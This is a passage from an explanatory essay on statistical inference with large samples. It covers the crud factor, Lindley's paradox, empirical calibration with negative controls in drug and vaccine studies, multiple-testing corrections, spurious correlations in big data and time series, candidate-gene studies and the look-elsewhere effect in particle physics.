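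Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013), in *Too Big to Fail*, surveyed large-sample studies in information systems research. Many of the papers relied only on a low p-value and a coefficient of the expected sign to support their hypotheses. Lin and colleagues used more than 300,000 camera sales on eBay to illustrate better practices, such as repeating the analysis on larger and larger subsamples and plotting the results. The estimated effect stabilises while its p-value keeps falling towards zero, which shows that the p-value depends partly on the sample size.

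None of this is a reason to prefer small samples. The psychology blog Data Colada describes reviewers who object to "overpowered" studies because a large sample makes even trivial effects significant. The blog replies that their complaint is really about the size of the effect, which they can look up in the results.

### Meehl's claim that everything correlates with everything

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, thought that in the social sciences a true difference is almost never exactly zero. He and David Lykken took questionnaires from 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors and cross-tabulated 15 variables on topics such as family background, leisure and college plans. All 105 pairs of variables had a statistically significant association, 96% of them with a p-value below 0.000001. With that many students, a correlation of 0.008 is enough for significance.

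Meehl called these background associations the "crud factor". They exist in the population, have real if tangled causes, and would show up again in another 57,000 students. In a 1967 paper, Meehl had considered a worthless theory that predicts one group will score higher than another. If the true difference is never zero and the sample is large enough to detect it, the theory has a 50% chance of getting the direction right and so receiving "significant" support, compared with 2.5% if the true difference were exactly zero. Better measurement and bigger samples therefore make it easier for a bad theory to pass this kind of test.

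The claim concerns associations in observational data and is much weaker for randomised experiments. When a coin flip determines who gets a pill, patients' other characteristics can correlate with getting it only by chance, and an inert pill has an effect of exactly zero.

### Lindley's paradox

Dennis Lindley, a British statistician, pointed out in 1957 that in a large enough sample, a p-value just under 0.05 can be evidence *for* the null hypothesis. Return to the ballot measure, and suppose that before the poll there is a 50% chance that voters split exactly evenly. The other 50% is spread equally over every possible share from 0 to 100%. Bayes' rule then updates these odds by comparing how probable the poll result is under each hypothesis. For a large n, the result favours the even split by a factor of about

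√(2n/π) × e^(−z²/2)

Holding z at 1.96, so that p is always 0.05, gives:

| Respondents | Share saying yes | p-value | Probability of an exactly even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.8% | 0.05 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 50.98% | 0.05 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.098% | 0.05 | 99% |

In the last row, the p-value is low because an even split fits the data only 15% as well as the best-fitting share. But the alternative covers every share from 0 to 100%, and nearly all of them fit the observed 50.098% very poorly. The average fit across all shares is about 0.13% of the best, so the even split fits more than 100 times as well as the alternative.

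The 99% depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If the alternative covers only shares between 49% and 51%, the probability of an even split drops to 70%. And if Meehl is right, a 50% chance that the effect is exactly zero is far too high for most questions in social science. But p = 0.05 is still weak evidence when n is huge. With a million respondents and the original assumptions, the data favour an uneven split only if the p-value is below about 0.0003.

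A commenter on Gelman's post *He's a history teacher and he has a statistics question* (2018) notes that many people recommend a stricter significance threshold as samples grow. The commenter accepts this, but points out that a confidence bound also keeps people from inferring a larger difference than the data warrant. Another advantage of the bound is that it doesn't require prior probabilities.

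### When the small difference is a bias

If the true difference is zero but a bias of 0.01 standard deviations separates the groups, the first table still applies. A study with 1,000 people per group gives a false positive about 6% of the time, only slightly more often than intended, while a study with a million per group gives one almost every time. A stricter threshold only raises the sample size at which this happens. A confidence interval no longer helps, because it narrows around the biased value instead of zero.

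Biases of this size are hard to avoid in health records, because the people who take a drug are often already sicker. Analysts can adjust for this *confounding* only if somebody recorded the differences. Veronesi, Grassi and colleagues (2020), in *Big data, observational research and P-value*, simulated studies in which selection bias alone produced a hazard ratio of 1.05, meaning that the event rate was 5% higher in one group than in the other. With 10,000 people, this spurious increase was significant 42.5% of the time. They also used real data to test 21 blood markers that, according to the literature, have no association with cancer deaths. After adjustment for age and sex, 15 of them were significant.

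### Drugs that should have no effect

Those blood markers are *negative controls*, cases where researchers believe the true effect is zero. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, used negative controls to test three common designs for studying drug side effects. They reproduced two published studies as closely as they could in databases covering 4.6 million and 11.2 million people, and ran the same analyses on drugs that should not cause the side effect being studied.

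One study used a *cohort* design to test whether isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, injures the liver. This design compares people who took the drug with similar people who didn't. The other study used two designs to test whether antidepressants such as sertraline cause bleeding in the stomach and upper gut. A *case–control* study compares people who had a bleed with people who didn't, to see whether those who bled were more likely to have taken the drug. A *self-controlled case series* compares periods on and off the drug within the same patient, which removes confounding by fixed traits.

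A drug qualified as a negative control if its label did not list the outcome or anything related, a standard reference book did not name it as a cause, and no published study linked the two. Thirty-seven drugs qualified for liver injury, 34 of which had enough data, and 67 qualified for bleeding, 46 of which did. About 5% of these should have shown a significant result by chance.

| Design and drug of interest | Estimated risk ratio | Negative controls significant | The same, after calibration | Calibrated p-value for the drug |
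|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort, isoniazid | 4.0 | 17 of 34 (50%) | 2 of 34 | 0.01 |
| Case–control, sertraline | 2.2 | 33 of 46 (72%) | 5 of 46 | 0.71 |
| Self-controlled, sertraline | 2.1 | 33 of 46 (72%) | 3 of 46 | 0.84 |

All three estimates for isoniazid and sertraline had ordinary p-values below 0.001. But in the case–control analysis, drugs thought not to cause bleeding appeared to multiply the odds of it by about 2.5 on average, so sertraline's estimate of 2.2 was not unusual. Some of these comparison drugs were poor choices, such as ulcer drugs, which people take because they already have a stomach problem. After six of the poor choices were removed, the average was still about 2.1.

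### Empirical calibration

The last two columns of the table come from *empirical calibration*, a method Schuemie and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It measures bias on the negative controls and adds it to the error of the result being tested.

1. Run the same analysis on every negative control. Take the logarithm of each estimated ratio, so that no effect becomes 0, and keep its standard error, s.

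2. Assume that each control's estimate is a bias plus sampling error, and that the biases follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation t. The estimates should then scatter around m with variance t² + s². Find the m and t that make the observed estimates most probable.

3. Take the log estimate for the drug of interest, y, and compute z = (y − m) / √(t² + s²).

4. Convert this z into a p-value in the usual way. An ordinary test is the special case in which m and t are both zero.

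For isoniazid, y is log 4.0, or 1.39, with a standard error s of about 0.20, and the ordinary z is 6.8. The cohort controls gave m = −0.05 and t = 0.54, so the calibrated z is 1.44/0.58, or about 2.5, and p is about 0.01. More patients would reduce s but not t, so even with infinitely many patients and the same estimate, the p-value would fall only to about 0.008.

Schuemie and colleagues then extracted effect estimates from the abstracts of 4,970 observational studies of medical treatments. As published, 82% of the estimates were significant. Assuming biases that average zero with t = 0.25, 38% of all the estimates were still significant, so they concluded that at least 54% of the significant findings would lose significance. With a larger bias (m and t both 0.5), 14% of all the estimates were still significant.

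The "at least" is doubtful. Nobody measured the bias in those 4,970 studies, and 0.25 is an assumption based on three examples. It is lower than the values in all three, but some later analyses with better adjustment have had much smaller values. Also, a finding that loses its significance is not necessarily false. The result does show that a modest, ordinary amount of bias could account for around half of the field's significant findings.

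### Depression treatments and vaccines

In *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018) applied the idea on a much larger scale. They compared 17 depression treatments on 22 outcomes in four US insurance databases, the largest with 131 million patients, and obtained 17,718 hazard ratios. Their 52 negative controls were now outcomes, such as ingrown nails, that no depression treatment should cause. They also made positive controls by adding simulated cases until the true hazard ratio was 1.5, 2 or 4, which let them calibrate confidence intervals as well as p-values.

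Calibration doesn't always change an estimate much. The hazard ratio for stroke on duloxetine compared with sertraline went from 1.13 (95% interval 0.81 to 1.61) to 1.11 (0.77 to 1.62). The analysis had already adjusted for 59,038 recorded characteristics.

Results from different databases also agreed better after calibration. The share of comparisons in which the databases varied little beyond what their standard errors predicted rose from 58% to 83%. Part of that gain is automatic, because wider error margins make any disagreement less surprising. In a tougher check against randomised trials, the calibrated results matched four of five known findings.

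The fifth was a calibrated hazard ratio of 1.43 (1.09 to 1.89) for decreased libido, with the higher risk on bupropion, even though trials show that bupropion causes fewer sexual side effects than sertraline. Guidelines suggest bupropion for patients who have sexual side effects on other drugs, so its users may well have had more such problems to begin with. Ingrown nails can't reveal that bias, because doctors don't consider them when choosing an antidepressant.

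Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues (2022) tested 25 variants of the usual designs on six vaccine groups in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*. They used 93 negative controls, which are outcomes not thought to be caused by the vaccines. One was a bruised toe after the 2009 swine flu vaccine. Among 156,467 vaccinations in one database, 14 people had a bruised toe within 28 days, against 3.4 expected from the previous year's rate, giving a significant rate ratio of 4.08. The self-controlled design gave a ratio of 1.07 (0.59 to 1.81) on the same records.

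Most variants produced far too many false alarms. Calibration brought the rate back towards 5%, but it also caused the methods to miss more real effects. Schuemie and colleagues had planned to report how many months each method needed to detect 80% of the positive controls, but switched to 50% because almost no method reached 80% in the study period. No method could clearly detect very small effects at the 0.05 level, even in the largest databases. The researchers conclude that detecting such weak effects in these databases requires accepting more false alarms.

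### The case against calibration

Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, called routine use of empirical calibration premature. The method assumes that the bias in the result of interest comes from the same bell curve as the biases of the controls, and nobody knows how often this holds. In their simulations, mild violations made the calibrated test too strict and extreme ones made it too lenient. A newly approved drug could plausibly violate the assumption, because doctors may prescribe it differently from the older drugs that serve as controls. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen also showed that calibration can cause many more real effects to be missed, and they preferred to describe random and systematic error separately.

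Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues replied in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) that the simulations were unrealistic. In one, every negative control showed an odds ratio near 3 while the hypotheses of interest had little bias. They argued that any sensible researcher who saw such controls would abandon the analysis, and that real controls vary much more. In a crude comparison of the painkillers celecoxib and diclofenac, the controls were biased in both directions, and so widely that no estimate between 0.6 and 2.1 could be significant after calibration, however large the sample. Matching similar patients removed most of the bias, and calibration then changed little. The researchers concluded that flaws in the data and design cause the loss of power, and that calibration only reveals it.

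They are right about power, since the extra "discoveries" of the uncalibrated test come from pretending that the bias is zero. On the main assumption they concede that they have no evidence it holds beyond the controls themselves, and the bupropion result two years later was a case where it apparently failed. (Two of the five, including Schuemie, worked for the drug company Janssen, which has an interest in how easily studies can declare a side effect.)

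Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, tested calibrated confidence intervals on simulated data from 50,000 people with a known true effect. With an unmeasured confounder, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect 31% of the time. Calibration raised this to 91% when the same confounder affected the controls, but made the intervals five times as wide. When the confounder did not affect the controls, coverage reached only 36%. Using 30 controls instead of five added a few points at most, so the choice of controls matters much more than their number. Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, works on a version that allows some invalid controls.

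### What to report

Researchers should first report the size of the effect, with its interval, in units a reader can judge. For a disease, this means the absolute risk in each group as well as the ratio. They should also state beforehand the smallest difference that would matter. If that is 0.1 standard deviations, an interval from 0.007 to 0.013 is strong evidence that the difference is too small to matter, which is more useful than "p < 0.001". Large samples are very good at showing that a difference is this small, provided the bias is small too.

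For observational data, the best available practice is to run negative controls and report the calibrated interval beside the ordinary one. *Method Validity*, guidance from OHDSI, the research network behind much of this work, recommends controls that share either the exposure or the outcome with the study question. In each control, the exposure must neither cause nor prevent the outcome. Studies that test many outcomes also need to correct for multiple testing.

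*Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* (Curman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared patients who had a stress diagnosis with patients who did not, in 399,615 matched pairs. It looked at eight skin diseases and used a p-value threshold of 0.00625 to allow for the eight tests. Ten of the 22 negative controls had p-values below that threshold before calibration, and none did afterwards. Twenty of the 22 were added after peer review. The only skin disease with a raised risk was hidradenitis suppurativa, which causes painful lumps. Calibration changed its hazard ratio from 1.20 (1.13 to 1.27) to 1.17 (1.00 to 1.37), with a calibrated p-value of 0.049, which is above the threshold.

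The biases in this study were small, with a t of only about 0.075, but sampling error was even smaller, so doubling the number of patients would narrow the calibrated interval by less than 5%. Curman and colleagues concluded that stress diagnoses "were not associated" with new skin disease, but their own interval is too wide to support that conclusion, since it includes both no effect and a risk more than a third higher. By the end of follow-up, 1.36% of patients with a stress diagnosis had developed the disease, compared with 1.04% of the others.

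## False positives from many comparisons

When there is no effect, a test with a threshold of 0.05 still gives a significant result 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), and with 100 tests it is over 99%.

### A million tests

Suppose a geneticist tests a million DNA variants for a link with a disease, and only 1,000 of them really affect it. The threshold is 0.05, and each test has 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is real. On average the geneticist will make

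- 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950 false discoveries
- 1,000 × 0.80 = 800 true discoveries

so about 98% of the discoveries are false.

Statisticians measure false positives in two ways. The *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests, is practically 100% here. The *false discovery rate*, the expected share of declared discoveries that are false, is 98% here.

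The *Bonferroni correction* limits the family-wise error rate to 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/1,000,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁸. The probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false positive among the 999,000 tests with no real effect is at most 999,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁸, or just under 0.05. This holds even if the tests are correlated, although the correction is then stricter than it needs to be.

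The new threshold reduces the test's power. An effect that a test detects 80% of the time at 0.05 has a typical z of 2.8. The new threshold requires a z of 5.45, which such an effect reaches only 0.4% of the time. If all 1,000 real effects are this strong, the geneticist finds about four of them.

In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead. To hold it at 5%, the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* works like this:

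1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest a limit of k × 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. With a million tests, the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the smallest p-value, 10⁻⁶ for the 20th and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the 1,000th.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Declare the k smallest p-values discoveries, including any that missed their own limits.

With m comparisons, a p-value cut-off of t lets through at most about mt false positives. If k results pass, the false share is about mt/k. Keeping that share at 5% requires t = 0.05k/m, so the cut-off loosens as more results pass. In the example, the cut-off is about 9 × 10⁻⁷, which gives about 18 true discoveries and one false one.

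The next table adds a second study with five times as many patients.

| Rule | Original study | Five times the patients |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 49,950 false, 800 true | 49,950 false, 1,000 true |
| Bonferroni | 0.05 false, 4 true | 0.05 false, 800 true |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 1 false, 18 true | 52 false, 988 true |

Without a correction, the extra patients do not remove any of the 49,950 false discoveries, but they make it possible to use a strict threshold without losing power. Since z grows with the square root of the sample size, five times as many patients raise a typical z from 2.8 to 6.3 and restore the 80% power. For a billion tests, about seven times as many patients would be enough.

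Bonferroni suits cases where even one false claim would do serious harm, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening where a few false positives do little harm. But Benjamini–Hochberg's 5% is an average over the whole list, so it may not hold for the 20 discoveries someone picks out as most interesting. *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* (Chen, Boehnke and colleagues, 2021) makes this point for genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which test variants across the whole genome. Benjamini–Hochberg also assumes that the tests are independent or positively correlated. A later version by Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli drops that assumption but divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For a million tests, this sum is about 14.

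The choice of correction matters less when there are few tests and the effects are strong. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) uses the example of a trial of home visits and child care for premature and low-birth-weight babies at eight sites. The programme's effect was statistically significant at seven sites without correction, six with Benjamini–Hochberg and five with Bonferroni.

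### Do hypotheses outgrow the data?

Jordan warned that hypotheses can multiply faster than the strength of the data, and for correlations a short calculation can check this. Take two unrelated columns with n independent records each. Their sample correlation has a standard error of about 1/√n. The chance that it lands more than z standard errors from zero is very roughly e^(−z²/2), so among m comparisons the most extreme should lie near the z at which m × e^(−z²/2) equals 1. Solving for z gives √(2 ln m), where ln is the natural logarithm, and so

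largest chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln m / n)

A table with 10,000 columns has about 50 million pairs of columns. With 1,000 rows, the largest correlation between unrelated columns will be about 0.19, which is large enough that many researchers would publish it. With a million rows, it will be about 0.006. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, prove a version of this for p independent columns, including normally distributed ones. Their limit for the largest correlation across n rows is 2√(ln p / n), which gives both values above.

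The number of rows needed to rule out chance correlations of a given size grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. A table with a million rows would need more than 10^1,000 columns before a correlation of 0.1 between two of them was likely to appear by chance. Jordan's worry is therefore misplaced for pairs of columns once there are plenty of rows.

Concern about chance patterns in large datasets is much better founded when analysts search combinations of columns. Cai and Jiang show that if ln p / n approaches a positive constant β, where p is the number of columns and n the number of rows, the largest chance correlation tends to √(1 − e^(−4β)) rather than zero. The number of columns in a real table doesn't grow that fast, but the number of combinations can. With k yes/no columns, there are 3^k combinations, because each column can be required to be yes, required to be no,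 or ignored, and ln(3^k) is about 1.1k. Chance patterns therefore stay strong if the number of columns grows in proportion to the number of rows.

Even so, with a million rows, chance correlations stay small across a great many combinations. There are more than 10^80 combinations of 168 columns, yet the largest chance correlation under the formula is only about 0.02. Jordan said that some combination will predict any outcome perfectly by chance, but this is true only of rules that apply to very few people. If the outcome is a coin flip, a rule that covers r people is right about all of them with probability 1/2^r. Among 10^80 rules, one that is always right is unlikely to cover more than about 270 of the million people.

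Chance correlations can be much larger when a dataset has few rows. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, took gene activity measurements from 90 people and tried to predict the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements. The lasso, a standard selection method, picked 25 of them, and its fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. There are about 5 × 10^91 ways to choose 25 measurements from 47,292. The natural logarithm of that number is 211, more than twice the number of people, so an exhaustive search could find a nearly perfect fit to pure noise. With 100,000 people, the same search would produce a chance correlation below 0.07.

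Fan and colleagues propose comparing the observed correlation with the best correlation that a search of the same size would find in noise. They estimate the distribution of that best correlation by simulation from the data. A result below its 90th or 95th percentile is hard to call a discovery. This standard accounts for the size of the search, but it is demanding because the lasso doesn't try every combination and so won't usually find the best chance fit.

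### Regularities that have to exist

Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, make a more sweeping argument against Anderson's claim that "the numbers speak for themselves." They use Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a structure has to be before some pattern is unavoidable.

One example is the string 01100110, which has no three equal digits at evenly spaced positions. Adding either a 0 or a 1 to the end creates such a triple, and all 512 strings of nine zeros and ones contain one. Van der Waerden's theorem generalizes this to any number of symbols and any run length: every long enough string contains an evenly spaced run of the same symbol. Ramsey's theorem does the same for relations. At any party of six, there are three people who all know each other or three who are all strangers. The same kind of pattern must appear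 for larger groups, and for relations among more than two items at a time, once the database is large enough.

These patterns depend only on size, so they also appear in data from a random number generator. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. Almost all long strings are *incompressible*, meaning that no program shorter than the string can produce it. These strings have most of the properties people associate with randomness. Calude and Longo conclude from this that "too much information tends to behave like very little information", and that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious.

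The theorems are correct but have little bearing on practice because the patterns they guarantee are tiny. If every pair of people in a database of a million is labeled similar or different, Ramsey's theorem guarantees, by a standard bound, a group of 12 people who are all similar to each other or all different. If coin flips decided the labels, the largest such group would have about 33 members. Any test that compares a pattern with what chance would produce therefore already accounts for the patterns the theorems guarantee.

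Pawliuk and Waddell (2018), in *Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, make this comparison with real data. A theorem by Goodman says that when every pair in a large group has one of two labels, at least about a quarter of all triples must be uniform, meaning that all three pairs have the same label. Labelling the pairs by fair coin flips also gives a quarter on average (2 × 1/8). Pawliuk and Waddell compared members of the 1984 US Congress on 16 votes, and called two members similar if they differed on no more than a chosen number of votes. Among Republicans, the share of uniform triples was at least 46% at every cut-off they used, clearly more than the quarter that is unavoidable in a large group.

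The step from "most strings are random" to "most correlations are spurious" also treats all possible databases as equally likely, but nobody collects databases by picking them at random from all that could exist. Calude and Longo themselves cite a benchmark in which compression software reduced files to about 86% of their size on average. A random string of 2,048 digits has less than one chance in 10^82 of shrinking that much, so ordinary files must be very different from typical strings. Calude and Longo say they are not attacking data analysis itself, and they acknowledge many successful uses of it. Their case against dropping theory altogether is reasonable, but the multiple-testing arithmetic supports it better than Ramsey theory does.

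### Series that drift together

The formula √(2 ln m / n) assumes independent records, but measurements taken over time often aren't. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule showed that unrelated time series can have large "nonsense correlations". The standard example is a pair of *random walks*, series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step.

For two independent random walks, the ordinary correlation coefficient averages zero, but its standard deviation levels off at about 0.49 as the series get longer. This makes it about as unreliable as a correlation from five independent pairs of observations. Each step shifts every later value, so extending the walks does not add independent evidence. A long walk also looks just like a short one after rescaling.

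A more flexible measure of association doesn't help. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) studies *distance correlation*, which runs from 0 to 1 and can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. Zhu and Xie simulated 2,000 pairs of walks at each length and also measured the association between the steps before summing them into walks.

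| Length of series | Average for the walks | Average for the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.510 | 0.244 |
| 500 | 0.512 | 0.078 |
| 5,000 | 0.500 | 0.025 |

At length 5,000, 82% of the pairs of unrelated walks had a distance correlation above 0.3. Xie and Zhu (2026) prove in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* that the usual tests for two rank-based correlations will declare independent walks related with a probability that tends to 100% as the walks get longer. At length 2,000, one of these tests treats any correlation beyond 0.044 as significant, but the correlation between unrelated walks has a standard deviation of about 0.47. Shuffling one series and recomputing the correlation, a common way to get a p-value without assumptions, also fails, because it destroys the drift that causes these large correlations.

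Chance correlations persist in long time series because of drift, not dependence over time as such. When series keep returning to a fixed average, these correlations shrink towards zero as the series get longer, as *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) notes. Analysts therefore usually check whether a series is *stationary* (its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time) and, if it isn't, analyse the changes from one period to the next.

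*Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hamzi, Clausel and colleagues, 2026) argues for a second check, which involves compressing each series with ordinary software and distrusting a high correlation between two series that compress well. Simple shapes are common, so two unrelated series can easily share one. In simulations of a simple equation that can produce either repeating or chaotic series, the correlation was beyond 0.3 (in either direction) for every pair of unrelated repeating series and for no pair of chaotic ones. The result for repeating series is expected, because at the setting used the equation eventually alternates between two values, so any two series are either exactly in step or exactly out of step.

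A more informative test used random noise of varying smoothness. With 500 time points, fewer than 5% of unrelated rough series had a correlation beyond 0.1, compared with roughly 25–40% of the smoothest. The rate was high for drifting series, whether rough or smooth, so Hamzi and colleagues recommend dealing with drift first. Their theoretical bound is less convincing than the simulations because a term they treat as constant changes with the length of the series.

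### Genes for depression

Before measuring the whole genome became cheap, geneticists tested *candidate genes*, which they chose because a link with the disease seemed biologically plausible. *The Genetics of Major Depression* counts almost 200 genes that researchers had tested for a link with depression by 2013. It lists pooled results for 26 of them, seven of which were significant at the 0.05 level. Chance could explain all seven. It would give only one or two significant results among 26 genes, but about ten among 200, and researchers are more likely to pool the studies of a gene that already looks promising.

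*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019) re-examined the 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten depression studies, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. It found no clear evidence for any of the gene variants that earlier studies singled out. As a set, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes.

Genome-wide studies test all the common variants and require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits this threshold to Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas. It is the Bonferroni correction for a million tests, as in the example above, and a million turned out to be a good estimate of the number of independent tests. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so their tests overlap. The international HapMap project estimated that testing every common variant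 in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters amounts to about 150 independent tests in people of European descent. The genome has about 6,000 such stretches, so *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* calculates a total of 900,000 independent tests.

The threshold depends on the population and the set of variants tested. In *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth*, 7.5 million variants were equivalent to 431,896 independent tests, which gave a threshold of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. *Variants in the FTO and CDKAL1 loci have recessive effects* included rarer variants and used a threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁹, based on 15 million independent variants.

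Chen and colleagues credit the strict threshold with producing robust, reproducible results in a field that had reported many findings nobody could replicate. For depression, genome-wide studies have identified dozens to hundreds of relevant places in the genome, each with a very small effect, according to *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*. The strict threshold also misses real effects, so Chen and colleagues simulated a looser one, 5 × 10⁻⁷. Of the extra discoveries, 18% were false in studies of about 20,000 people, compared with 8% in studies of more than 120,000. As in the table of a million tests, loosening the threshold produces a smaller share of false discoveries when samples are larger.

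### Bumps in particle physics

Physicists who look for a new particle often don't know its mass, so they count collisions across a range of masses and look for a bump above the smooth background. A random bump could appear at any mass, so the chance of seeing one somewhere in the range is much higher than at one particular mass. Physicists call this the *look-elsewhere effect*. They report a local significance, for the mass where the bump appeared, and a global significance, which accounts for all the masses searched.

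By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery only when a signal is at least five standard errors, or "5 sigma", above the expected background. Chance produces an upward fluctuation that large about once in 3.5 million tries. In 2012 two teams at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, announced the Higgs boson after each had reached about that level. In ATLAS's paper later that year, the local significance, which considers one possible mass alone, was 5.9 sigma. Correcting for the search across all masses from 110 to 600 GeV (a unit of particle mass) reduced it only to 5.1.

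In December 2015 the ATLAS and CMS teams both reported an excess of photon pairs at a mass of about 750 GeV, where no known particle exists. In ATLAS's published analysis the local significance was 3.9 sigma, which means that random variation would produce an excess at least that strong at that particular mass about one time in 21,000. The global significance, which counts the chance of such an excess anywhere in the search range, was only 2.1 sigma, or one in 56, as if the team had looked in about 370 separate places. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers on what the particle might be. By August 2016 the teams had about four times as much new data, and the excess had disappeared.

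The excitement was understandable because CMS had a weaker bump at nearly the same mass, and a second experiment that checks a mass suggested by the first needs little correction for the look-elsewhere effect. But the global figure accounted only for the masses within one search, and the two teams run hundreds of searches. An occasional coincidence like this is much less surprising across all of them.

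### Objections to routine correction

Kenneth Rothman, an epidemiologist, rejected such corrections in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990). Corrections start from the idea that chance explains everything in the data until proven otherwise. Rothman thought this contradicts the premise of empirical science, that nature follows regular laws which observation can reveal. Corrections also hide real effects, and he thought scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong. It also seems odd that the evidence for one association should weaken because the researcher examined others, and a researcher could avoid the correction by publishing eight results in eight papers.

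In the example of a million variants, 98% of the uncorrected leads are false even though nature is perfectly regular. Following up 50,750 leads to find 800 real ones would be a poor use of money. Rothman's advice makes more sense for a few comparisons that each have a good rationale, provided the researcher reports all of them so that readers can decide how much to discount the results.

The objection that families of tests are arbitrary is a good one against Bonferroni, but weaker against Benjamini–Hochberg. If the geneticist tested two million variants instead of one million, and 2,000 were real, the Bonferroni threshold would halve, but the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off would stay the same because it depends on the mix of real and null effects, which would not have changed.

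Gelman, Hill and Yajima object on different grounds. Like Meehl, they doubt that effects are ever exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about estimates with the wrong sign or a badly wrong size. Their alternative is a *multilevel model*, which estimates all the effects together and pulls each one towards the average. Suppose a school's raw estimate is y with standard error s, and the true effects across schools follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation t. The new estimate is a weighted average:

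(y/s² + μ/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

Partial pooling moves noisy estimates a lot toward the overall mean and precise ones hardly at all. If two schools' estimates each have standard error s, pooling divides the z-score for their difference by √(1 + s²/t²), where t is the standard deviation of the true effects across schools. With s = 10 and t = 5, the raw z-score has to reach 4.4 before the difference counts as significant. The data determine how strict this threshold is, because t is estimated from how much the schools vary.

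Gelman and colleagues tested the multilevel model on simulated results from eight schools that offered coaching for a college entrance exam, with small true differences between the schools. Of the ordinary pairwise comparisons, 7% were significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. With the multilevel model, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. At least one comparison was significant in 47% of the ordinary analyses and in 5% of the multilevel ones. When true differences are large, the model can be less strict than a standard correction. For average mathematics scores in US states, it supported more confident comparisons than the official method, which controlled the false discovery rate.

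This works better than Bonferroni when the effects are similar in kind and the bell curve describes them fairly well. It would work badly for the million variants, where 999,000 effects are zero. Even with five times the patients, a single bell curve would shrink every estimate by about 96%. The z of a real effect would fall from 6.3 to about 1.2, and the geneticist would discover almost nothing. A model for such data has to allow for many null effects and a few real ones. Chen and colleagues tried such a method, which calculates each variant's probability of having no effect, and got results similar to Benjamini–Hochberg's.

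Gelman and colleagues say that controlling the false discovery rate may make particular sense in genetics. They also concede that a classical correction "may not be such a bad idea" for a 2007 study of attractiveness and the sex of children. In that study of about 2,000 people, 52% of the babies of "very attractive" parents were girls, compared with 44% for everyone else, with a p-value of 0.015. Real differences in sex ratios are typically below one percentage point, so the assumption of no effect is close to the truth.

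The attractiveness scale had five levels and the survey had several waves, from which Gelman and colleagues count 20 plausible comparisons. The result is not significant at the Bonferroni threshold for 20 comparisons, which is 0.0025. They had to work out the number from the survey's design because there was no record of the comparisons the researcher had made.

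## Analyses and models chosen after seeing the data

Correcting for multiple testing requires a count of the tests. Often even a rough count, like the 20 in the attractiveness study, is impossible because the researcher ran only one test but chose it after looking at the data.

### The garden of forking paths

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes a hypothetical researcher who expects Democrats to do better on a short mathematics test when the questions are about health care, and Republicans to do better when they are about the military. The researcher could count the pattern as support for the theory if it appeared only among men, because men might be more ideological, or only among women, because women might respond more to context. The researcher also has to decide which points on a seven-point scale count as Democrat and whether to drop independents. The same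 theory therefore allows many tests, and looking at the data is enough to suggest which ones will support it.

Suppose there is no effect in either sex, and the researcher looks at the averages and tests only the sex with the larger gap. The result is significant whenever either sex would have given a p-value below 0.05, which happens 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²). With eight separate groups, the figure is 34%. A Bonferroni correction based on the number of tests run would leave the threshold at 0.05, because the researcher ran only one.

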